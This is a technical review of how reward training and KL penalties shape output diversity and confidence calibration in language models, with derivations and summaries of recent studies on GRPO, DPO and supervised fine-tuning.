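As a remedy, they propose an entropy bonus restricted to plausible tokens. Confusingly, they call this set a trust region, though it doesn't limit the size of an update. An ordinary entropy bonus spreads probability over the entire vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsensical at any given point. If the bonus moves a total of 0.0001 of the probability onto nonsensical tokens at each position, a response of 8,192 tokens has a 44% chance of containing none of them. In their experiments, a mild ordinary bonus improved results on MATH when responses were limited to 512 tokens and worsened them when the limit was 4,096 or more.

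Restricting the bonus to the smallest set of tokens with 99% of the total probability kept the average top-token probability on MATH at about 0.92. Accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.3% on MATH and from 64.1% to 67.0% on Countdown. These gains are small, but they show that the further rise in top-token probability from 0.92 to 0.99 was not necessary for accuracy.

### How much a KL penalty preserves

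The clip doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the starting model, so a developer who wants to preserve that model's variety needs something else. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that in a simple model with several correct actions and a wrong one, REINFORCE and GRPO without a KL penalty put all the probability on one action in the limit of endless training, provided that the learning rate is small enough.

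How close a KL penalty keeps the policy to the reference depends on the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ and on the differences between rewards. The optimum of the KL-regularised objective is the tilted policy, which multiplies the reference odds between two outputs by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$ when their rewards differ by $\Delta r$. With a coefficient of 0.01 and a reward difference of 0.1, such as a small bonus for formatting or brevity, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000. Two outputs that were equally likely in the reference policy would then have 99.995% and 0.005% of their combined probability.

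GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) centre their account on this point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They note that the optimum is in effect a single solution at a KL coefficient of 0.001, and conclude that diversity collapse is a natural consequence of optimising the objective correctly, regardless of the algorithm. Sinha and colleagues, by contrast, treat the KL term as a counterweight to the pressure to collapse, and one that needs careful tuning.

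Their disagreement largely disappears when equal and unequal rewards are considered separately. When rewards differ slightly, GX-Chen and colleagues are right that a weak penalty allows almost complete concentration on the highest-reward outputs. When all correct answers earn exactly 1, as in most RLVR, the optimum keeps their reference ratios, as in the four-output example, so lowering the coefficient doesn't make rare solutions more likely relative to common ones. The optimum therefore can't explain why training sometimes makes a rare correct answer even rarer relative to a common one.

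GX-Chen and colleagues propose changing the optimum with mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), which raises the reward of good samples that have low probability under the reference policy. Two outputs are equally likely at the optimum when $r+\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for both. In the four-output example, correct outputs A and B had reference probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, and $\beta$ was 0.25. Raising B's reward from 1 to $1+0.25\log 2\approx1.17$ would make the two equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA improved diversity without reducing quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

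Spreading probability uniformly over good outputs clearly makes sense for molecules. It is less clearly desirable for long mathematical solutions, because a correct but rambling solution has a very low reference probability and would receive a large bonus.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that output diversity keeps falling without a KL penalty. Adding one preserves some diversity, and strengthening it preserves more, but the penalty also lowers accuracy on the training problems. The paper suggests that this tradeoff explains why researchers disagree about whether the penalty is useful, since it helps when the base model is already capable but holds back learning when the base model is weak.

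### Forward and reverse KL

The standard penalty is the reverse KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which averages over the policy's outputs. The forward KL divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's outputs. Textbooks call reverse KL mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the collapse seen with GRPO and related methods to the mode-seeking property.

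This can't be the whole explanation. The textbook result applies when a distribution is too simple to match its target, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks. If the policy can represent the target, both divergences reach their minimum when the policy matches it, including all its modes. Policies also collapse without a KL penalty of either kind.

The choice of divergence seems to matter in practice. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that pass@k fell in models trained with a reverse KL term or no KL term, and that forward KL improved both pass@1 and pass@k. On problems outside the training domain, the models trained with reverse KL could still solve only about 85% of those they had solved before training. The paper likens forward KL to rehearsal, because the model keeps training on an "anchor" set of the starting model's outputs.

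GX-Chen and colleagues warn that a forward KL penalty also has an optimum of its own, which need not cover all the modes. One can work it out. Maximising expected reward minus $\beta$ times the forward KL gives

$$\pi(y \mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)}$$

where the constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. For two outputs that are equally likely in the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, a coefficient of 0.01 gives odds of about 20 to 1. Reverse KL gives 22,000 to 1. So forward KL also allows concentration, but a far milder kind.

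The two penalties also differ in how strongly they raise the probability of a token that the policy has nearly stopped sampling. Suppose the reference policy gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.2, and the current policy gives it 0.001. In the softmax model, the reverse KL penalty raises the token's logit at a rate of only $0.0055\beta$, because the policy almost never samples it. Forward KL raises it at $0.199\beta$, about 36 times as fast.

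### Penalties in practical implementations

Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so software estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that common ways of doing this do not apply the penalty that developers intend. With $u_t=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a sampled token, two estimators are in wide use:

$$K_1=-\log u_t\qquad\qquad K_3=u_t-1-\log u_t$$

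Both estimates are correct on average, but training uses their gradients, which depend on whether the software subtracts the estimate from the reward or adds it to the loss.

| Estimator and position | What its gradient does on average | Training in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | Penalises reverse KL as intended | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | Nothing, the average is zero | Often unstable |
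| $K_3$ in the reward | Follows a badly biased direction | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | Penalises forward KL at each token | Stable |

When $K_1$ is used in the loss, its expected gradient is zero because the reference probability does not depend on the parameters and $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy. This setting therefore adds noise to the gradient without penalizing KL divergence.

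GRPO usually puts $K_3$ in the loss, so its penalty is a token-by-token forward KL and the tilted policy is not its exact optimum. The forward KL also undermines the claim in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that GRPO collapses because it minimises reverse KL. However, this penalty applies only at positions in responses that the current policy writes. If the policy has stopped beginning solutions in a certain way, the penalty does not train it on the rest of such solutions, whereas a penalty computed on a fixed set of the starting model's outputs would.

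Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH problems with one update per batch. With a penalty coefficient of 0.05, using $K_1$ in the reward outperformed using $K_3$ in the loss. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Larger coefficients lowered performance in both settings. When training used responses from policies several updates old, the two stable penalties prevented breakdowns that occurred without a penalty. Shah and colleagues did not measure calibration.

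### The trade between accuracy and calibration

In *CARE-RFT*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured calibration with and without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on MATH problems, using GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that uses whole-sequence probability ratios. They ran each algorithm with no KL penalty, with a reverse KL penalty (coefficient 0.04), and with a new penalty described below. They tested calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, using agreement among ten samples as the confidence score. The MATH scores are pass@4.

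| Qwen2.5-3B | MATH, % | TruthfulQA accuracy, % | TruthfulQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.0 | 48.9 | 0.102 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 61.0 | 35.0 | 0.210 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 51.0 | 48.0 | 0.125 |
| GRPO, new penalty | 60.0 | 46.5 | 0.132 |
| GSPO, no penalty | 70.1 | 30.4 | 0.260 |
| GSPO, reverse KL | 59.0 | 46.9 | 0.131 |
| GSPO, new penalty | 69.3 | 45.9 | 0.139 |

With GRPO, the reverse KL penalty prevented most of the rise in ECE but also halved the gain on MATH. The pattern was the same for DAPO and for the larger model, though the larger model's ECE rose by only about 0.06 without a penalty.

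Li and colleagues describe the models trained without a penalty as overconfident, and the entropy of their next-token distributions fell close to zero. But the calibration figures alone don't show that confidence rose. Under GRPO, TruthfulQA accuracy fell by 13.9 points while ECE rose by 10.8. The loss of accuracy alone could have produced that increase, even if the ten samples had agreed as often as before training. For every algorithm and both model sizes, ECE rose by less than accuracy fell. The KL penalty may have protected calibration on these questions mainly by preserving the model's knowledge. The models were trained only on mathematics, and these results don't show how the penalty affects calibration there.

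The loss of half the MATH gain is surprising given how accurate the optimal tilted policy would be. With a coefficient of 0.04 and a 0/1 reward, that policy multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion, so it would almost always solve a problem that the reference policy solved once in a million attempts. The penalty must have limited accuracy in some other way, presumably by slowing training so that it ended far from the optimum.

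Li and colleagues blame the size of the penalty on tokens that the reference policy considers unlikely. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.9, the reverse KL term for that token is $\log 900$, or 6.8. Their alternative, a skew reverse KL, compares the policy with a mixture of itself and the reference policy:

$$\sum_{a}\pi_\theta(a)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\alpha\,\pi_\theta(a)+(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}$$

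With $\alpha=0.8$, the term for the same token is about 0.22, which is roughly its upper bound of $\log(1/0.8)$. The penalty for adopting a new line of reasoning is therefore limited. In the table, $\alpha=0.8$ recovered nearly all the MATH gain and kept ECE within 0.01 of the reverse KL runs. At $\alpha=0.9$, both MATH and ECE were slightly worse.

They also ran GRPO on the 3-billion-parameter model with only one kind of update. Without a KL penalty, reinforcing only right answers raised ECE to 0.19 and made the model overconfident. Penalising only wrong answers raised ECE further, to 0.242, but made the model underconfident in its right answers, and its MATH score fell from 41% to 29%. This conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' finding that penalising only wrong responses improved pass@k at every $k$. When a reverse KL penalty was added to the run that penalised only wrong answers, the MATH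 score fell by only one point and ECE was 0.171.

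## How sharpening changes confidence scores

Li and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA do not show whether GRPO without a KL penalty made the models more confident or only less accurate. Distinguishing the two requires comparing the change in confidence with the change in accuracy. Researchers also use "sharpening" for two different things, so it matters which distribution became sharper.

### Concentrated outputs and extreme scores

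So far, "sharpening" has meant that a policy puts its probability on fewer responses. Xie and colleagues instead use "distribution sharpening" to describe a pattern in confidence scores. Their models' confidence is close to 0 on questions where accuracy is low and jumps to nearly 1 once accuracy passes some threshold, with few scores in between.

A policy can concentrate its outputs without producing extreme confidence scores. It might write the same proof every time and then give "Yes" a probability of only 0.6 when a user asks whether the proof is correct. Another policy might word its answers in fifty different ways and still give "Yes" a probability of 0.999 after each one. When the whole response is a single label, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, the probability of the response is also the confidence score, so concentrating the outputs also makes the scores more extreme.

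### Change in confidence minus change in accuracy

A model's average overconfidence is its average confidence $\bar c$ minus its accuracy $a$. Training changes it by

$$\Delta(\bar c-a)=\Delta\bar c-\Delta a$$

so overconfidence grows only when average confidence rises by more than accuracy. If confidence goes from 0.80 to 0.90 while accuracy goes from 60% to 75%, the model is more confident than before but less overconfident, because the gap has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.15. If accuracy falls, the gap grows even at constant confidence.

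In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and had it write a confidence score with each answer. Averaged over seven test sets, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6% and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.472 to 0.199. If the model was overconfident at every level of confidence, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Average confidence would then have been 0.911 before training and 0.905 after, so nearly all the improvement in ECE would have come from higher accuracy. For a model trained on programming problems, the same calculation gives a fall in average confidence from 0.87 to 0.76, although ECE varied a lot between the three training runs.

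Xie and colleagues give the same explanation for the lower ECE of their own GRPO-trained model, as do Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*.

### A calibrated 0.70 after tempering

Suppose that a model answers questions with two options and gives its preferred option a probability of 0.70 on each of them. The preferred option is right on 70% of the questions, so the model is calibrated. Tempering with a power of 4 changes the probability to

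$$\frac{0.7^4}{0.7^4+0.3^4}=\frac{0.2401}{0.2482}=0.967$$

The top choice is unchanged and still right 70% of the time, but confidence in it has risen by 0.267.

The result looks slightly better if the model samples its answers instead of always giving its top choice. Before tempering, it picks the preferred option 70% of the time and the other option 30%, so its accuracy is $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=0.58$. After tempering, it rarely picks the other option, so its accuracy rises to 0.69, while its average confidence in the sampled answer rises from 0.58 to 0.94.

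With two options, tempering multiplies the log-odds of the preferred option by the power:

| Confidence before | Confidence after, power 4 |
|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.691 |
| 0.60 | 0.835 |
| 0.70 | 0.967 |
| 0.80 | 0.996 |
| 0.90 | 0.9998 |
| 0.95 | 0.99999 |

Tempering keeps questions in the same order of confidence, so AUROC doesn't change, however bad the calibration becomes. This holds until the scores saturate, which means they are so close to 1 that the software stores them as the same number.

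Rounding sharpened confidence scores can lower AUROC by creating ties. For example, 300 questions with 100 each at calibrated confidences of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 give an AUROC of 0.760. If the software rounds to three decimals, tempering with a power of 4 turns both 0.90 and 0.95 into 1.000, and AUROC falls to 0.741. At a power of 32, the 0.60 also becomes 1.000 and AUROC falls to 0.5. In real scores, differences well past the third decimal can still separate more accurate answers from less accurate ones. When Xie and colleagues sorted BoolQ answers from the released Qwen3-4B-Instruct into ten groups by confidence, nine groups had an average confidence that rounds to 1.000, but accuracy in those nine ranged from 65% to nearly 100%.

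With more than two options, tempering can change how questions rank by confidence before any scores saturate, because the result also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. If one question's top option has probability 0.50 and a close rival has 0.49, a power of 4 raises the top option only to 0.52. If another question's top option has 0.45 and five others have 0.11 each, the same power raises the top option to 0.98, so the question that started with lower confidence now ranks higher. Reward training is even less uniform because it does not apply the same power to every prompt.

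### Why a 0/1 reward produces a jump

Tempering pushes every top-choice score above one half towards 1 but leaves some scores in between. A reward for right verdicts goes further. Suppose that a model has given an answer, and that among all answers it can't distinguish from this one a share $p$ is correct. It then outputs "Yes, this is correct" with probability $c$ and "No" otherwise, and earns 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. "Yes" is right with probability $p$ and "No" with probability $1-p$, so the expected reward is

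$$cp+(1-c)(1-p)=(1-p)+c\,(2p-1)$$

The average reward is linear in the confidence $c$. If the accuracy $p$ is above one half, the reward rises with $c$, so the best $c$ is 1. If $p$ is below one half, the best $c$ is 0, and at exactly one half, every $c$ gives the same average reward. For example, when $p$ is 0.7, a calibrated $c$ of 0.7 gives an average reward of 0.58, while a $c$ of 1 gives 0.70.

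Xie and colleagues used this reward for the self-evaluation questions in their GRPO run, and on trivia the trained model's confidence does jump near 50% accuracy. The same reasoning applies to a model that picks directly from listed options. According to *SanSi* (2026), a 0/1 reward trains the answer rather than the probability.

A KL penalty softens the step. With a reverse KL penalty, the optimum is the tilted policy, and the rewards of "Yes" and "No" differ by $2p-1$ on average, so

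$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\log\frac{c_{\text{ref}}}{1-c_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{2p-1}{\beta}$$

where $c_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy's probability of "Yes". Starting from 0.5 with a coefficient $\beta$ of 1, a $p$ of 0.7 gives a confidence of 0.60. Xie and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.001. At that strength a $p$ of just 0.505 already gives 0.99995, so the penalty makes almost no difference to the optimum.

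A step also removes some of the ranking. If $p$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a calibrated score has an AUROC of 0.83, while a score that is always 0 or 1 has an AUROC of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.25. In Bereket and Leskovec's synthetic task, where the true rates were also evenly spread, the calibrated and GRPO-trained models came close to these figures.

The 0/1 reward produces a jump because it scores only the sampled verdict. A reward that depends on the probability itself can have its optimum in between. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward is

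$$p\log c+(1-p)\log(1-c)$$

Its derivative, $p/c-(1-p)/(1-c)$, is zero only at $c=p$. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) gives this proof and adds that the second derivative is negative, so the point is a maximum. For a $p$ of 0.7, the average reward is −0.61 for stating 0.7, −1.05 for stating 0.967, and minus infinity for stating 1. *Rewarding Doubt* adds a small constant in training to avoid the infinite penalty, but the model then can't learn to distinguish between confidences very close to 0 or to 1. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) lists the Brier and spherical scores as other proper scoring rules with the same optimum.

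### When maximum likelihood gives calibration

The cross-entropy loss of supervised training is this logarithmic score with the sign reversed, so the policy that minimizes it is calibrated on the training distribution. No real model reaches that minimum, but a weaker condition is enough for calibration. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities would lower its expected loss.

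Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.7. Replacing every 0.7 with 0.6 lowers the cross-entropy on those questions from 0.696 to 0.673. A large network can learn this replacement with a few extra layers, so ordinary training should learn it. A model can therefore be calibrated but still far from the most accurate predictor.

#### Limited models and small data sets

A model that is too simple to carry out the replacement can be miscalibrated even at its lowest possible loss. Błasiok and colleagues give the example of logistic regression on one variable. Cases labelled 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and cases labelled 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3, with equal numbers of each. Between −1 and 1 the two labels are equally common, so the true probability there is 0.5. A logistic curve can't stay flat in the middle and then jump, so the best-fitting one climbs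 from about 0.19 to 0.81 over that range. Cases to which it gives 0.8 therefore have label 1 only half the time.

The condition also concerns the loss on new data, whereas training lowers the loss on the training data. Błasiok and colleagues think this difference explains why Guo and colleagues' image classifiers, which fitted small data sets almost perfectly, were overconfident. Language models train on so much text that the two losses are nearly equal.

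#### Unrepresentative data and changed tasks

Maximum likelihood training matches the frequencies in the text, so a misconception repeated in 70% of the passages on a topic gets a probability of 0.70. A model that is calibrated on a mixture of subjects can also be miscalibrated on the individual subjects. For example, if two subjects are equally common and accuracy is 80% on one and 60% on the other, a confidence of 0.7 is correct on average but off by 0.1 on each subject.

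A further problem arises when users want the probability of an answer rather than a token. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, use agreement among sampled responses, grouped by meaning, as the confidence score. To correct a miscalibrated score, training has to shift the probability of every wording of an answer at once, starting with the first token. They argue that this is easy to learn only if the model can predict from the question alone how often it will give each answer. Such a prediction seems plausible when the question is the capital of France, but not when it is a mathematics problem that takes a page of work. They fully prove only one of the three steps in this argument.

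The researchers tested the idea in over 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, drawing 50 responses to each question. Nearly all the base models, defined as models with pretraining only, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. The same models were underconfident when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality of the responses.

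Sharpening would improve calibration when a model is underconfident. If the most common answer has a 70% share and is right 97% of the time, tempering with a power of 4 raises its share to 96.7%, close to its accuracy. Whether a given amount of sharpening harms calibration therefore depends on how the model's confidence compares with its accuracy beforehand. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models were typically overconfident, but were underconfident on grade-school mathematics when they reasoned step by step.

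### Effects on sequence probability

Sharpening changes sequence probability most directly, and much of the change can be unrelated to correctness. Suppose a model gives the right answer 90% of the time, in ten equally likely wordings, so that each wording has a probability of 0.09. If training concentrates all of that probability on one wording, its sequence probability rises from 0.09 to 0.90, although the model is right as often as before.

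Small changes in token probability also compound over the length of a response. In a 200-token response, raising every token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the sequence probability from 0.13 to 0.82. A confidence score based on sequence probability reflects how predictable the text is. After sharpening, the score may be closer to the model's accuracy or well above it, depending on the response length and the number of acceptable wordings.

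### Answer labels that copy the reasoning

When a model answers with a label at once, a 0/1 reward acts directly on the label probabilities and pushes them to the extremes. When it reasons first, the label probability can be extreme without any further training. The probability of answer A, given only the question, is an average over the possible reasoning texts $z$:

$$\pi(A \mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(A \mid x,z)$$

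Software that reads the probability of the final label gets only $\pi(A \mid x,z)$ for the one text $z$ that the model wrote. If 70% of the texts conclude with A and 30% with B, and the label always matches the conclusion, the label probability is near 1 in every response, so a single response can't show the 70/30 split.

Yaldiz and colleagues tested whether labels follow the reasoning. They replaced the reasoning in Qwen3 models' answers to commonsense and content-moderation questions with reasoning that the same model had written for another question and that led to a different label. The answer switched to the label of the inserted reasoning in at least 92% of cases, and its probability was still close to 1. If the label depended on the model's own assessment of the question, the conflict with the inserted reasoning should have lowered that probability.

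They conclude that reward training can't fix this, because the starting model almost never produces a response with moderate label probability that the training could reinforce. Such responses are indeed rare, but having more of them would not help much. The 0/1 reward depends on which label the model outputs, so a right answer at 0.6 gets the same reward as a right answer at 0.99.

*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) shows a similar effect in models that answer questions about images. The researchers had a model reason and answer, then do both again with all the earlier text still in its context. After one such round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. Only the text preceding the answer had changed. The researchers note that the reasoning need not contain the answer word for word.

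Confidence scores can also become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) studied Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a reasoning text, using the same parameters. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher answer log-probability predicted a right answer with reasoning off and a wrong one with reasoning on. A threshold chosen to select the better answers in one mode would therefore select the worse answers in the other.

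### Yes/no self-evaluation

The step function applies to P(True) and similar scores if training rewards the verdicts, as Xie and colleagues' GRPO run did. Ordinary RLVR rewards only the answers. It can still change the probability of "Yes" because the same parameters produce the answers and the verdicts, but the reward gives no reason to expect a particular direction. The released Qwen3-4B-Instruct already had extreme scores before Xie and colleagues trained it. The derivation would explain those scores only if the model's earlier training had rewarded similar verdicts.

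The problem of copied conclusions may also affect self-evaluation. If the prompt contains a full solution that argues confidently for its result, "Yes" is a natural continuation whether or not the solution is right.

### Written confidence under a correctness reward

Verbalised confidence differs from the other scores because a correctness reward doesn't constrain it at all. Suppose that the model writes an answer $y$ and then a number $q$, and that the reward depends only on $y$. The part of the policy gradient that acts on the number is

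$$\mathbb{E}_y\Big(\big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\;\mathbb{E}_q\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(q \mid x,y)\big)\Big)=0$$

When a model states its confidence after its answer and the reward depends only on the answer, the reward does not, on average, push the confidence score towards either overconfidence or calibration. For any given answer, the gradient terms for the score average to zero, for the same reason that a baseline does not bias the gradient. If the score comes before the answer, the reward can affect it systematically, because the score can then influence what the model answers.

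The confidence number can still drift. Updates to the solution also affect it through the shared parameters, and each batch makes the numbers that happened to follow right answers more probable. The reward doesn't correct these accidental changes, because a model that writes 0.95 after every answer gets the same reward as a perfectly calibrated model with the same answers.

Fan, Gao and colleagues found that written scores cluster on a few values. After GRPO, the scores were as concentrated as if the model used fewer than ten values equally often. They already clustered before training, so the reward did not create the clustering. Clustering loses ranking information because right and wrong answers often share the same score. Replacing the written score with a probability-weighted average of the possible digits raised AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 for the GRPO model and from 0.644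 to 0.765 for the model before training.

### Agreement when samples repeat an error

Agreement among samples estimates the probability of the policy's most common final answer, so it rises whenever training concentrates the distribution over final answers. Sharpening that distribution by tempering doesn't change which answer is most common, so confidence rises while the majority vote is right only as often as before. Reward training can also change which answer is most common, and the extra agreement is justified if the new answer is correct and the old one was wrong.

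*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shows that a model's samples can agree with each other and still often be wrong. On GPQA, OpenAI's gpt-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 over 50 samples, compared with 0.82 for the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, but its majority answers were right slightly less often (48% against 52%). Its agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. The data came from students who wrote their own prompts, but a smaller rerun with fixed prompts and recorded model versions gave the same average agreement for each model. The paper suggests that post-training may be responsible but does not test this, and the two models differ in many other ways.

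Althoubi's comparison is better controlled because it only switches reasoning on or off, but it tests the effect of reasoning, not reward training. He measured the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. With reasoning on, this probability rose in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. The models make fewer errors with reasoning, so the averages cover different problems. When Althoubi included only problems on which the model made at least two errors in each mode, the probability still rose in all nine combinations with enough data.

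Majority voting did not get worse overall, because reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, from 37% to 14%. The remaining errors are harder to detect by checking for agreement, however, because the samples disagree on them less often.

In the extreme case, every sample gives the same wrong answer. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) identifies this as the case where agreement-based uncertainty estimates collapse. Althoubi cites a measurement by Tan and colleagues, who drew 15 samples per question and used entropy over the answers' meanings to detect errors. AUROC was 0.88 for errors on which the samples differed and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for errors that all the samples repeated. Drawing more samples would not solve the problem, because if a policy gives the same wrong answer 98% of the time,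 a thousand samples will only produce a more precise estimate of that 98% agreement.

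## Supervised, reward and preference training compared on seven tasks

Cross-entropy training and training with a 0/1 reward should produce very different confidence scores, even when both use the same questions. Xie and colleagues at Amazon tested this by training one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, one with GRPO and one with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They also measured the confidence of five released models.

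### Five released models

Four of the seven tasks have a fixed list of labels: BoolQ; CommonsenseQA and HellaSwag, which are multiple-choice tests of everyday reasoning; and AG News, which asks for the topic of a news article. On these tasks, confidence is the normalised answer-label probability. The other three need a free-form answer: GSM8K, TriviaQA answered from memory, and TriviaQA with up to five retrieved documents. For these, confidence is the normalised probability of "Yes" in self-evaluation. The table gives ECE.

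| Model | BoolQ | CommonsenseQA | AG News | HellaSwag | GSM8K | TriviaQA | TriviaQA with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.149 | 0.196 | 0.132 | 0.182 | 0.069 | 0.255 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.100 | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.181 | 0.124 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.154 | 0.295 | 0.211 | 0.357 | 0.121 | 0.411 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.129 | 0.200 | 0.179 | 0.181 | 0.045 | 0.231 | 0.148 |
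| GLM-4-9B | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.086 | 0.016 | 0.137 | 0.315 | 0.164 |

All five models had their highest ECE and lowest accuracy on TriviaQA without documents. For Qwen3-4B, ECE ranged from 0.069 on GSM8K to 0.255 on TriviaQA. Outside the two trivia tasks, nearly all of its confidence scores were close to 1, so ECE was within about 0.02 of the error rate, which was 7.5% on GSM8K and 20.4% on HellaSwag. Despite the lower ECE on GSM8K, the scores distinguished correct from incorrect answers less well there (AUROC 0.773) than on TriviaQA (0.829).

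Xie and colleagues report the jump in confidence from near 0 to near 1 across models, but give detailed figures only for Qwen3-4B, whose answers they sorted into ten equal groups by confidence. Only the two trivia tasks have groups on both sides of this jump. On TriviaQA without documents, answers in the third-lowest group had an average confidence of 0.23, and 24% were correct. In the next group, average confidence was 0.98, and 34% were correct.

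On GSM8K, even the least confident group had an average confidence of 0.93, and 76% of its answers were right. On the label tasks, confidence could not fall to zero, because if the model picks its most probable label, the normalised score is at least 0.5 with two options and 0.2 with five.

### Training data and objectives

Xie and colleagues took 5,000 examples per task, 35,000 in all, from the benchmarks' training splits. The data included self-evaluation questions about right and wrong answers, so every method also trained the model on the kind of judgment later used as its confidence score. Each run lasted 1,600 steps.

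The supervised run used the benchmarks' own labels on the four label tasks. On GSM8K and TriviaQA it used self-distillation, training on responses from the original model. For each GSM8K problem, several solutions were sampled and the first with the right final answer was kept. For each TriviaQA question, sampling continued until a response contained one of the accepted answers as a substring.

GRPO used groups of eight responses, a clip of 0.2 and a KL coefficient of 0.001. A response received a reward of 1 if it gave the correct label, the correct final number in GSM8K, a trivia answer that contained an accepted answer, or the correct verdict in self-evaluation. Otherwise it received 0.

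DPO trains on pairs with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy. Xie and colleagues argue that this drives the model towards overconfidence because the loss depends only on relative probabilities.

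How strong the effect is depends on $\beta$. Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers a model can't tell apart are correct. "Yes" is then the preferred verdict in a share $p$ of the pairs, and "No" in the rest. If the model says "Yes" with probability $c$ and the reference policy with probability $c_{\text{ref}}$, the average loss is lowest when

$$\log\frac{c}{1-c}=\log\frac{c_{\text{ref}}}{1-c_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

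With a $\beta$ of 1 and a reference probability of 0.5, the best confidence $c$ equals $p$, so DPO would produce calibrated verdicts. Xie and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.05. With the same reference probability, a $p$ of 0.6 then gives a confidence of 0.9997, the same as tempering a calibrated score with a power of 20. At this setting, confidence under DPO should therefore jump from near 0 to near 1 around 50% accuracy, as it does with a 0/1 reward.

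The rejected response for GSM8K and TriviaQA was an empty string. These pairs train the model to write an answer instead of nothing, but they don't compare a right answer with a wrong one. The runs also used different amounts of data. The DPO run used 16 pairs per step (25,600 in total), while the supervised run used 32 examples per step (51,200 in total).

### Confidence after each kind of training

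The first three numeric columns below are averages over all seven tasks. The last two give the average AUROC separately for the label tasks and the self-evaluation tasks.

| Training | Accuracy, % | ECE | AUROC | AUROC, labels | AUROC, self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.2 | 0.163 | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.822 |
| Supervised | 82.0 | 0.034 | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.910 |
| GRPO | 80.6 | 0.135 | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.851 |
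| DPO | 81.3 | 0.117 | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.777 |

Supervised training gave by far the best confidence scores, with a lower ECE than the other trained models on every task. Higher accuracy explains little of this, since average accuracy rose by 3.8 points while ECE fell by 0.129.

Compared with the original model, GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE on all seven tasks. GRPO also raised average AUROC by 0.003, which is too little to count as an improvement without repeated runs or margins of error. Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that the two methods degraded the reliability of confidence, but this is true only in comparison with supervised training.

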